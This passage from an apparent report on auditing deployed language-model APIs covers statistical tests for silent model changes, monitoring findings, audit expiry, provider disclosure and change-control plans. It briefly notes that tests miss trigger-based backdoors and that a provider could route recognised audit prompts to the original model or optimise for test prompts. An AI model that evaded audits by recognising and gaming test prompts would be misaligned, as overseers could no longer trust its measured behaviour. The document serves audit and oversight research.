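The method can detect changes that a reader would miss. Dima and colleagues added a line to Llama 3 70B's system prompt telling it to ignore the statement that it was the darkest and saddest model ever. Its book reviews still looked normal, but their average sentiment across 3,000 reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1. Telling the model instead to ignore the statement that it was the brightest and happiest ever also lowered the average, to 0.48.

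### Comparing whole answers

Gao and colleagues' method, Model Equality Testing, starts from a function called a kernel, which scores how similar two answers are. For yes-or-no answers, the kernel can be 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The auditor then compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between them. The result is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

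$$\mathrm{MMD} = E_{PP}[k] + E_{QQ}[k] - 2E_{PQ}[k]$$

where $E_{PQ}[k]$ is the average score of an answer from $P$ paired with an answer from $Q$. In the fund's case, two old answers match 58 per cent of the time, two new ones 50.5 per cent, and an old and a new one 52 per cent. The MMD is therefore 0.58 + 0.505 − 1.04 = 0.045. Without an update it would be zero.

For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. If each word is one token, "The bank is based in London" and "The bank is headquartered in London" match at five of six positions. The measure is crude, since one extra word near the start shifts every later word to a different position. With small samples, it still worked better than the alternatives they tried.

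To turn the MMD into a p-value, the auditor can pool the two samples, split the pool at random into two groups and recompute the MMD, repeating the split many times. If 1 per cent of the splits give an MMD at least as large as the original, the p-value is 0.01.

Gao and colleagues tried this on 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with ten answers of up to 50 tokens to each. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test's median power was 77.4 per cent against models that they had compressed or watermarked (altered so that software can later recognise their output). The test was much weaker at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. When one model replaced another, the test detected the change every time, except between members of the Llama family, where it detected about three-quarters of changes.

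The test could also detect further training on material unrelated to the prompts. After a model had been trained for one pass on 1,000 examples of computer code, the test detected the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia text more than half the time. This suggests that training seldom affects only its intended subject, which helps an auditor who doesn't know what a provider has altered.

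In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one company) whose providers said they served Llama models. The outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released. The test had a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, so chance would account for one or two of the 11. Some of the 11 had outputs that differed more from those of Meta's weights than a different model's would have. Each test cost less than a dollar, which is cheap for one audit but adds up if the auditor repeats it every hour.

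### Reading the probabilities

Some APIs return log probabilities with each token, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. An auditor can learn far more from these than from the tokens alone. If an update lowered the fund's chance of "invest" from 73 to 70 per cent, an auditor who counted answers would need more than 1,700 runs on each date for a difference of that size to reach a p-value of 0.05. With log probabilities, the auditor can read off both figures, with some noise from rounding in the provider's arithmetic.

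The method in *Log Probability Tracking* uses a very small query. The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. After doing this several times on each date, the auditor averages the log probability of each token separately for the two dates. The test statistic is the average size of the difference:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)} \right|$$

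where $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ on the two dates, and $n$ is the number of different tokens that appeared. Shuffling the responses between the dates gives a p-value, as in Model Equality Testing. The letter "x" has nothing to do with what the system is for. The method relies on the fact that most modifications touch all of a model's weights and therefore move its probabilities on almost any input.

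To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models, some changed by only one step of training. They scored each method by its AUC, which is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Log Probability Tracking scored 0.915, a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions 0.878, and Model Equality Testing 0.670. The margins of error for the first two overlap a good deal, so it is uncertain whether Log Probability Tracking is more accurate than the algebra quiz. It is much cheaper, though. At GPT-4.1's prices, sampling each prompt once an hour would cost $0.14 a year with Log Probability Tracking, $146 with Model Equality Testing and $332 with the quiz.

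The main restriction is access to log probabilities, which 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded through OpenRouter (23 per cent) returned. A company can also unintentionally make the method more expensive. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

### Looking for near-ties

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes using the near-ties that make replay unreliable. Their method, B3IT, works when an API returns only text. They call an input that produces a tie a border input.

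Suppose two tokens are well ahead of all the others and one scores $d$ higher than the other. At temperature $T$, the model picks the leading token with probability $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$, which is 50 per cent if the two are tied. If an update shifts the gap from 0 to 0.05, the probability rises to only about 51 per cent at temperature 1, but to 99.3 per cent at temperature 0.01. If the tokens had started a full point apart, the model at temperature 0.01 would have picked the same one practically every time, both before and after the update. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change to the weights becomes very easy to detect from a tied input and almost impossible to detect from an untied one.

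Exact ties should be extremely rare, but rounding and batching make them common enough to find. The auditor sends short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps any that produce more than one answer as border inputs. With 2,000 prompts per endpoint, Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints. To monitor an endpoint, the auditor collects 50 reference answers for each of up to five border inputs. Each later check needs only three new answers per input.

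The simplest rule, raising an alarm whenever a token appears on one date but not the other, would often give false alarms with only three new answers per input. If two tokens are tied, all three answers will be the same 25 per cent of the time even if nothing has changed. With ten new answers, this would fall to 0.2 per cent. Chauvin and colleagues keep three answers but average the total variation distance over the border inputs. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each token. A move from an even split between two tokens to only one of them gives a distance of 0.5.

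On a similar set of altered models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to run at temperature 0, reached only 0.61 at a comparable cost and 0.88 for $67. B3IT cannot work if the API hides the first output tokens, as happened with two endpoints on Amazon's cloud service. It would also stop working if a provider installed batch-invariant kernels, since the model would then always break a tie the same way at temperature 0. But the auditor would then hardly need B3IT, because a single changed answer at temperature 0 would show that something had changed.

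| Method | What the auditor needs | Sample for one comparison | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on text features | Text | 11,000 to 22,000 short texts on each date | Detects a 3-point difference in a mixture of two models |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 250 answers of up to 50 tokens on each date | Median power of 77% against compression and watermarking |
| Log Probability Tracking | Log probabilities | 10 one-token answers on each date | AUC of 0.915 on small changes |
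| B3IT | Text, and an input that produces a tie | For each of five inputs, 50 reference answers and 3 new ones | AUC of 0.9 on small changes |

### What monitoring has found

Because one-token queries are cheap, Chauvin, Le Merrer and their co-authors could monitor 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each day's 24 responses with the previous 24, and flagged a change only if the test statistic exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They chose this strict rule by judgement, and its error rate is unknown.

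They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, which works out at 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid version of a model, so there were slightly fewer separate events. Rates varied widely between companies. Fireworks had nine suspected changes in a combined 4.1 years of monitoring, while OpenAI had none in 6.9 years. (The monitoring ended well before Facchini's second round of requests in September 2026.)

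Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This partly reflects the sample, since most of the endpoints served such models. It is still a problem for anyone who treats an open model as a fixed reference, because the service that a hosting company builds on the published weights can change even though the weights don't.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

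In the later B3IT study, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Outsiders could confirm one of them because it coincided with an entry in Together AI's public changelog for 29 January 2026, when the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, larger model. Two more may have been related to another entry. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier rate. But eight is a small number, and the researchers had selected cheap endpoints, which may be less stable than others.

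### Checking repeatedly without raising false alarms

A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate is reasonable for an auditor who runs it once. If the auditor runs it every hour for a year on a system that never changes, it will produce about 438 false alarms. Running it hourly on 189 unchanging endpoints would produce more than 200 false alarms a day.

A similar problem arises when an auditor keeps adding to one sample. Suppose the auditor repeatedly collects ten more answers, recalculates the p-value from all the data so far, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05. Each recalculation is another opportunity for a chance run of unusual answers to push the p-value below 0.05, and an auditor who continues indefinitely is practically certain to see this happen eventually. The Bonferroni correction can fix this only if the auditor decides in advance how many times to test. For a year of daily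 checks, it would lower the threshold to about 0.00014, making small changes very hard to detect.

Sequential tests allow the auditor to look as often as they like. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use one that works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the old and new systems behave differently. For each prompt, they compare an answer from the old system with one from the new and multiply the stake $W$ accordingly:

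$$W_n = W_{n-1} \times \bigl(1 + \phi(\text{old answer}) - \phi(\text{new answer})\bigr)$$

The function $\phi$ represents the auditor's betting strategy. Suppose the fund's auditor suspects that the model has become less generous, and sets $\phi$ to 0.15 for yes and −0.15 for no. If the old answer is yes and the new one is no, the stake is multiplied by 1.3. If the answers are reversed, it is multiplied by 0.7, and if they match, it stays the same.

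Without an update, each kind of mismatch happens 21 per cent of the time, so the bet is fair and the expected stake remains 1. By Ville's inequality, a stake that starts at 1 and cannot grow on average has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check after every answer, for years if necessary, and raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20. For a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is $1/\alpha$.

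If the chance of a yes has dropped to 55 per cent, the favourable mismatch happens in 31.5 per cent of pairs and the unfavourable one in 16.5 per cent. The stake then tends to grow, typically reaching 20 after about 125 pairs of answers. With a larger change, the stake would grow faster and the auditor would need fewer pairs.

In Richter and colleagues' version, software gives each answer a score between 0 and 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. A small neural network then learns $\phi$ from the earlier answers, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the direction of the change. They also let the auditor ignore small differences by dividing each multiplier by $e^{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. The stake then grows only if the behaviour has changed by more than $\epsilon$.

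Richter and colleagues trained three open models to undo their safety training and compared 10 altered versions of each with the original. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80 per cent of the time within 2,000 answers. When they compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent. In two settings where the difference was within a set tolerance, the test raised a false alarm in 3 of 24 runs, though with so few runs that could be chance.

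These tests have practical drawbacks. Each round needs an answer from the old system, so an auditor who has lost access to the old snapshot can continue only until the stored answers run out. The stake also tends to shrink while the system stays the same, so a change that comes after a long stable period may take longer to detect. Restarting with a fresh stake every month would help, but each restart adds its own 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Even without restarts, an auditor who watches 189 unchanged endpoints should expect up to nine false alarms, though that is few enough to investigate.

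### What a detected change means

With a large enough sample, a test will detect differences that nobody cares about. If the fund's model went from 70 to 69 per cent yes and the auditor ran the pitch 100,000 times on each date, the p-value would be about one in a million. The p-value measures how hard it is to explain the difference by chance, and the auditor still has to decide whether one percentage point matters. Richter and colleagues' tolerance is meant to exclude differences too small to matter, but someone has to choose its value. In one experiment they set it to the difference made by new sampling settings, and in another to the difference made by adding worked examples to the prompt. A regulator might reasonably choose a stricter value.

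This problem is worse for the more sensitive methods because their inputs are unrelated to the audited task. The fund can't tell from a shift in a model's output after the letter "x" whether founders with French names now get less money. One of the 37 suspected changes was on an endpoint run by the company Chutes, where the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think this was probably a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts text to tokens and back. They recommend their method as a cheap first check for deciding when a fuller investigation is worthwhile, which for the fund would mean running the original audit questions again.

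Detecting a change doesn't identify its cause either. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, 50 times for each of five prompts, and compare its preferences with a stored record. Across four models, they estimated that an audit of 250 requests costs between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents. The test was very good at detecting when one model had replaced another, but it also often raised an alarm when only the settings or the system prompt had changed. Instructions to answer in lowercase or in JSON, a structured data format, set it off at least 99 per cent of the time for DeepSeek Flash. These are false alarms for someone checking only whether a reseller has swapped the model, but correct detections for someone auditing the whole system, since a new system prompt can change the answers as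 much as a new model can.

A test that finds no change is only limited evidence that the system is unchanged. The test may have too little statistical power, and even a powerful test covers only the inputs it includes. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed to find highly isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model behaves normally unless the input contains a particular trigger. If a change affects one prompt in 10,000, a test set of 250 randomly chosen prompts has about a 2.5 per cent chance of including an affected prompt. One-token methods can also miss changes that take effect later in an answer, such as a setting that makes the model stop sooner. Miao and colleagues point out that a company that recognises an auditor's prompts can send those to the original model and everyone else's to a cheaper one.

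## How long an audit result stays valid

When a monitoring test shows that a model has changed, the old audit may still be right. Suppose the venture capital fund's auditor reported that the model favours founders from elite universities, and an update then made its assessments of all founders slightly more favourable. The report would still be true, but if the auditor had also measured the advantage, that figure might now be wrong. How long a result stays valid therefore depends on what it claims as well as on how often the system changes.

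### What became of four audited models

Facchini measured the same advantages repeatedly, first in four models and later in their replacements. The start-up in the pitch made an AI language-learning tool. Each of the 36 founder names suggested one of two genders and one of six origins. Facchini paired every name with Harvard, Oxford, Tsinghua and one lower-ranked university from each of their countries, which made 216 profiles. Each model received every profile 25 times, so a full run took 5,400 requests per model.

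The first round, on 14 September 2025, covered OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a version of Mistral Large, and DeepSeek-V3.1, which Facchini accessed through Together AI. A year later, Facchini tested GPT-4.1 again, along with newer models from the same four developers and one from Anthropic. A third round, on 18 and 19 October 2026, tested six models on six different pitches. The three rounds took 248,400 requests over 13 months.

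By the second round, three of the original four models were no longer available. Together AI withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 from its pay-as-you-go service on 14 May 2026, Mistral retired its model on 31 May, and Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June. On 14 October, four days before the third round, OpenAI announced that GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. After that date, nobody will be able to repeat any part of the 2025 audit in the same way.

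The old and new models both favoured founders from elite universities, but not always in the same way. In 2025, the DeepSeek model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded about €30,400 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only €9,400 more. An auditor who tracked only the amounts would have reported that the bias had fallen by more than two-thirds.

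The change is large enough to alter an audit's verdict. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline in American employment regulation, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is less than 80 per cent of the most successful group's. The rule doesn't cover university background or venture capital, but it gives a sense of scale. Facchini's figures imply that the 2025 model funded other founders 89 per cent as often as those from elite universities, which would pass the test, and that its successor funded them only 63 per cent as often, which would fail.

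The choice of units can also determine whether an auditor reports that an advantage has grown. From the older Mistral model to the newer one, the elite advantage rose from 0.23 to 0.51 standard deviations but fell from about 24,100 to 19,700 euros. The newer model's offers varied much less overall, so a smaller gap in euros amounted to more standard deviations.

For Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, Facchini compared a model tested in 2025 with a successor tested in 2026, so the effect of the new model cannot be separated from the effect of anything else that changed during the year. Only the two OpenAI models were tested on the same day. The successor's elite advantage was about €25,000, compared with €13,000 for the older model, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

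### How much warning providers gave

Facchini also read the public documentation and contracts of the five developers and Together AI to find out what they promise customers before changing or retiring a model.

| Company | Minimum notice in its documentation | Notice in practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
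| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Removal date only for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement among the models in the study |

In both cases where Facchini could compare a promise with what happened, the company gave half the notice it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason for shortening it in this case. The promises appear in documentation that the companies can edit at any time. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay stable or that the customer will be told about changes to it.

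Facchini distinguishes two kinds of change. In product drift, a name comes to point to a different model, or to none. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how the model is run, for instance by adding a filter. Anthropic makes the firmest promise that a pinned version will not change, but the promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. On 1 July 2026, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter.

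Companies usually publish dates for product drift but seldom for version drift. Facchini found no document recording a change that could explain why GPT-4.1 answered differently after a year. OpenAI may have changed how it served the model or replaced the model behind the name, and the outputs alone don't show which.

### The theory of evidence anchoring

From these findings Facchini developed a theory of when an audit result can still serve as evidence. It depends on where the audited property resides, which may be in one particular model or in a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. If the fund ran an open model on its own machines, an audit would describe that model until the fund altered it. If a provider runs the model, a flaw peculiar to one snapshot may disappear with the snapshot. A bias that many models share, perhaps because they learned from similar data,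 will probably survive the replacement, but the auditor's figures for it may not. Facchini calls evidence about a single model "misanchored" in this last case, and makes four propositions about it:

1. **Class persistence.** If a whole class of models shares a property, that property survives when the provider alters or replaces one of them.
2. **Object-bound expiry.** Evidence about one specific model expires through version drift or product drift, whether or not the property persists.
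3. **Unobservable expiry.** If a third party controls the model, neither the organisation using it nor the regulator can see the expiry in the evidence or in the model's response, and no provider has to announce it.
4. **Misanchored accountability.** An organisation that relies on such an audit has to answer for a model that someone else controls, and its evidence may describe one that has already gone.

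The study supports class persistence for the elite-university advantage. In the third round, the advantage passed a strict test in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Facchini chose to study this property partly because it was present in every model, which made persistence more likely. The proposition is also close to being true by definition, because if the advantage had vanished from the newer models, a defender of the theory could have said it had belonged to the individual models all along.

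At the start of an audit, the auditor doesn't know which properties will persist. For example, GPT-4.1's advantage for French names did not last.

The main evidence for object-bound expiry is that GPT-4.1's nine measured effects, taken together, changed more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). All four successors also differed from the models they replaced. However, Facchini's software did not record in 2025 which model the provider reported using, and OpenAI's billing history no longer goes back that far, so the evidence that both rounds used GPT-4.1 is the code that sent the requests. Only part of the audit expired. Facchini could rule out a change as large as 0.2 standard deviations for five of the nine effects, including those for elite education and gender. A fund that had filed all nine figures would have needed to withdraw some but could have kept others, at least as approximations.

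The documents support the claim that nothing obliges providers to announce every change, though large customers may have private contracts with better terms. One person classified the 43 passages with help from Anthropic's Claude, although some of the passages were Anthropic's own. Calling changes "unobservable" is a little too strong, since auditors can detect many of them by comparing samples of answers. Most users see only a single answer, which can't reveal a change.

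Misanchored accountability follows from the other three propositions, and Facchini did not test it separately. The theory came after the first two rounds of data, so its fit with those data doesn't count as a successful prediction. Facchini predicted only the direction of the third-round effect in advance. This is one preprint about one task, and it examines only shared properties of models that a provider controls. It makes a good case that an audit can go out of date within a year without any action by the organisation that commissioned it, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

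Facchini suggests two remedies. An auditor could test a property across a provider's successive models, so that the evidence still applies after a model is replaced. This works for a general finding such as "these models favour elite universities", but not for a rule with a numerical limit, as the DeepSeek example shows. Alternatively, regulators could require providers to keep fixed versions stable, give notice, and state in every response which model produced it.

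### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall examined disclosure more widely with their Silent Updates Scorecard. It has 29 questions for developers, on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety evaluations, worth up to 37 points. The nine developers averaged 16.4 points, or 44.4 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

The developers disclosed a lot about their models at launch but much less about later changes. Eight of them keep a changelog, but only three or four (Abraham and Bucknall give both figures) describe changes in how an existing model behaves. None of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

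Seven of the nine developers publish numerical safety results, but those results are hard to connect to the model that answers a customer. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for instance, refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers request names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't identify which dated snapshot produced its figures. An auditor who receives an answer from the dated model therefore can't trace it to a particular evaluation, and Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that makes such tracing possible.

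That zero depends partly on a strict standard. According to Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4.7, its evaluations used the final released snapshot, so anyone who trusts the model name in Anthropic's responses could connect an answer to the report. Abraham and Bucknall don't accept this, because the provider writes the name itself and an outsider can't check it. Some of the report's figures also come from other internal versions. Another reason for caution is that Facchini found Claude Fable 5.1's elite advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks while the name in its responses stayed the same. With only two runs, though, Facchini couldn't tell a lasting change from ordinary variation.

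The total scores are less certain than the zero. One person scored the companies using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how much two raters would have disagreed. Meta restricted access to its API during part of the study, which may have affected its position. A low score means outsiders can verify little, though the company may still keep careful records internally.

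### Auditing at fixed intervals

The simplest response to changing behaviour is to repeat the audit on a schedule. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, has required yearly bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023. The employer can plan and budget for the audit, and doesn't have to wait for the provider to announce a change.

The drawback is that the date of the next audit does not depend on when the model changes. If a model changes once, at a random moment between two yearly audits, the employer will rely on an outdated result for six months on average. Auditing every six months would reduce that average to three months but double the cost.

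In two monitoring studies, Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 and about 2.4 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random, 42 per cent of endpoints ($e^{-0.86}$) would go a full year without one at the lower rate, and 9 per cent would at the higher rate. The true shares are probably higher, because in the larger study most endpoints showed no change while some changed more than once. Many of the changes might also make no difference to a hiring tool.

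### Auditing when something changes

Instead of waiting for a date, a regulator could require action whenever a particular event occurs. Laws often refer to a "material" or "substantial" change without saying how large that is. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers, which could be added to existing rules:

- A *capability trigger* applies if a change moves benchmark scores past a set threshold, significantly alters how often the model refuses requests in a fixed safety test, or gives it a dangerous capability it lacked before. The provider must then repeat the full safety evaluation.
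- A *drift trigger* applies if answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount. The provider must update its documentation.
- A *component trigger* applies if the provider changes something around the model, such as the system prompt, filters, tools or routing. The provider must record and disclose the change within a fixed period.

Google's redirection of requests from Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash would probably have set off the component trigger, because it changed the routing. The unannounced change in GPT-4.1 would have been harder to catch, because it could have set off only the drift trigger, and only if the fixed prompts happened to reveal it. Even then, OpenAI would have had to update its documentation, but nobody would have had to repeat the fund's audit.

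The fund therefore needs its own triggers for a new audit. Facchini recommends that organisations start one when they see a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed server fingerprint, instead of leaving these to the IT department. They should also record which model answered each request, and keep the audit's exact prompts and scoring rules. Otherwise a difference between two audits could come from changes the auditor made.

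Triggers can lead to too much auditing as well as too little. Correcting a spelling mistake in a system prompt would count as a component change. A one-line disclosure would take almost no effort, but a full audit after every such edit would be wasteful, and customers who receive hundreds of notices may stop reading them. A high threshold avoids this but misses small changes that matter to a particular user. Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers may game thresholds by optimising for the test prompts while the model changes elsewhere. They suggest rotating the prompts or keeping some of them secret.

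A repeated audit can give a false impression of change. For three of GPT-4.1's nine effects, including the one for women, the difference over the year was less than twice the difference over the following five weeks, and Facchini could not rule out ordinary variation. An auditor could run the first audit two or three times within a few weeks to estimate how much results ordinarily vary, then compare later differences with that variation.

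### Monitoring all the time

In a 2022 proposal described by Facchini, Minkkinen and colleagues went further and called for continuous auditing, with near-real-time checks inside the organisation that operates the system. Because the organisation would be checking itself, an outsider would still have to examine its methods and records before others could rely on the checks. Minkkinen and colleagues also assumed that the organisation could change the system if a check failed. The fund can switch to another model or stop using one, but it can't repair GPT-4.1.

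Vadlamani and colleagues treat continuous auditing as a statistical problem. The auditor states a constraint, estimates from incomplete and noisy data how likely the system is to be violating it, and intervenes when that probability becomes too high. The fund might require the model to back founders from non-elite universities at least 80 per cent as often as founders from elite ones. Each day, its software would send the model a few test profiles and update the estimated probability that the ratio had fallen below 80 per cent. If that probability passed, say, 90 per cent, the partners would take over the decisions until they had investigated.

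This works only if someone can state the constraint precisely. Vadlamani and colleagues note that regulation already contains some numerical definitions of fairness, whereas much work on AI safety still assumes that people will recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it. They add that if an AI model does the monitoring, someone has to audit that model too.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, the American standards agency, collects practical difficulties of this kind. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. It lists what practitioners find hard but doesn't measure how common each problem is.

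Participants complained that they had no trusted standards for monitoring, and often didn't know what to measure or what to do when they found an anomaly. They also wanted agreed baselines, and thresholds for deciding when to act on a deviation. Accuracy is especially hard to measure because the right answers may arrive late or never. The fund might wait ten years to learn whether a start-up was a good investment, and by then the model that recommended it would be long out of use.

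Limited information and money also make auditing harder. A company that uses someone else's model sees only part of the system, and the developer has reasons to keep the rest confidential. Records may be scattered over several services. Detailed logs can expose users' private information, but removing it makes the logs less useful. Human reviewers are expensive and can't keep up with a system that answers thousands of questions an hour. Rao and colleagues also list the best monitoring frequency as an unsettled question in the field.

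### Matching the schedule to the claim

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each claim in an audit about as often as the things it depends on change. A company's governance, safety culture and security arrangements change slowly, so a thorough assessment once or twice a year may be enough. New releases, further training and serious incidents should each prompt a review. For the model's behaviour and settings, which can change at any time, they want automated monitoring that sends an alert when the system departs from what the auditor certified.

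Their proposal concerns safety and security at the leading AI companies, but it adapts easily to the fund:

| Claim in the audit | What could make it untrue | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| A partner reviews every offer before the fund makes it | A change in the fund's working habits | Once a year |
| The model funds men and women at similar rates | A new snapshot, redirect, filter or system prompt | After each such change |
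| The model still answers as it did during the audit | Any change, including an unannounced one | Every day, by software |

The daily check makes frequent full audits unnecessary. Running all 5,400 of Facchini's requests every week would take 280,800 requests a year for a single model, more than the 13-month study used in total. A one-token test costs a few dollars a year at most. If the fund ran that test daily and repeated the full audit only after an alarm, it would need roughly 5,000 to 13,000 audit requests a year at the rates Chauvin and colleagues found, plus some for false alarms. The auditor's time would probably cost more than the requests. A yearly full audit would still be worthwhile even without an alarm, because a one-token test can miss a change that affects only certain questions.

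Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification" as a way to apply their rule that findings lapse when their conditions no longer hold. Each certificate would list the changes that require a new evaluation. After such a change, the certificate would carry a flag or a lower rating until the auditor completed a review. Information security and aviation already have similar arrangements. But AI systems may change far more often than aircraft operators do, and auditors have not agreed on how large a change has to be before it matters. Brundage and colleagues also warn auditors against over-reacting, but they do not specify a threshold.

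More frequent auditing can also threaten the auditor's independence, because an auditor who monitors one company all year may come to depend on its fees or worry that an unwelcome finding will end the contract. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. They doubt that frontier AI auditors could stay below that level, because there are so few companies to audit, and they call for research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company being audited.

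Every schedule also requires permission to test the model. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that forbid benchmarking or could discourage it. Cohere bans it explicitly, though it had the second-highest score for disclosure. Most of the others prohibit using their models to develop competing products, and it is unclear how far that restricts independent audits. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. Without one, a provider that dislikes an auditor's findings could cut off access before the next round.

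## Auditing systems that keep learning, and approving changes in advance

If the venture capital fund's assistant saves a note after every conversation, it may change several times in a morning. A full audit after each change would be impractical, so an auditor can instead examine which changes the system is allowed to make and how the organisation decides whether to keep them.

### How a system changes without a new model

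A saved note can help with some questions and hurt with others. Suppose an investment fails and the assistant saves the note "Be careful with founders who have no technical co-founder". This may improve its advice about software companies and worsen its advice about restaurants. Any error in the note will also be hard to discover, because the fund will reject more of these founders and never learn how they would have done. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to reduce the risk of such feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning.

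New tools can immediately add to an AI system's abilities. A model that is poor at arithmetic can become reliable at it once it has a calculator, but it loses that ability if the calculator breaks.

Extra computation can raise or lower the assistant's accuracy. Suppose the assistant answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and an engineer makes it answer five times and report the majority answer. If the attempts are independent, it will now be right 68 per cent of the time. But on a question that it previously got right 40 per cent of the time, the same change lowers its accuracy to 32 per cent.

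Continued training changes the weights themselves, and its effects can spread beyond the subject of the training, as Gao and colleagues found when they trained models on computer code. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how this could happen inside an AI company. The company evaluates a model when staff first start using it, then trains it on the company's own code and connects it to other models. Different teams may also adapt their own copies. Each adjustment looks minor, but together they can change what the system can do. The paper analyses laws and does not measure how often this happens.

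To measure the effect of memory, an auditor can put the same questions to three copies of the assistant: one with no memory, one with the memory it had at the last audit, and one with today's. All three need to be read-only. Otherwise the assistant may save notes about the auditor's test pitches and use them when it assesses real founders.

### The three parts of a change control plan

Regulators of medical devices have gone furthest in approving changes in advance. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance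 on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), has the same three parts as the December 2024 edition.

The first part describes the planned modifications. In slides from January 2025, the FDA advises manufacturers to include only a limited number of specific changes that they can test. For each change, the manufacturer states whether the software will be updated automatically or manually, and whether all devices will get the same version. A plan might cover retraining on new scans from the same kind of patient, or accepting images from another make of scanner. It can't cover a change that takes the device outside its intended use.

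The second part is the modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The manufacturer must keep the test data separate from the training data and set the pass mark before it sees the results. The protocol also covers how the manufacturer will tell users about an update and monitor the device afterwards. The FDA recommends a table that links every planned change to the methods for testing it.

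In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change by comparing the modified device with the unmodified one. It also considers how the changes affect one another and the combined effect of making all of them, because changes that are acceptable individually can cause problems together. For instance, a faster version of the software might work well on sharp images but fail on those from a newly permitted scanner.

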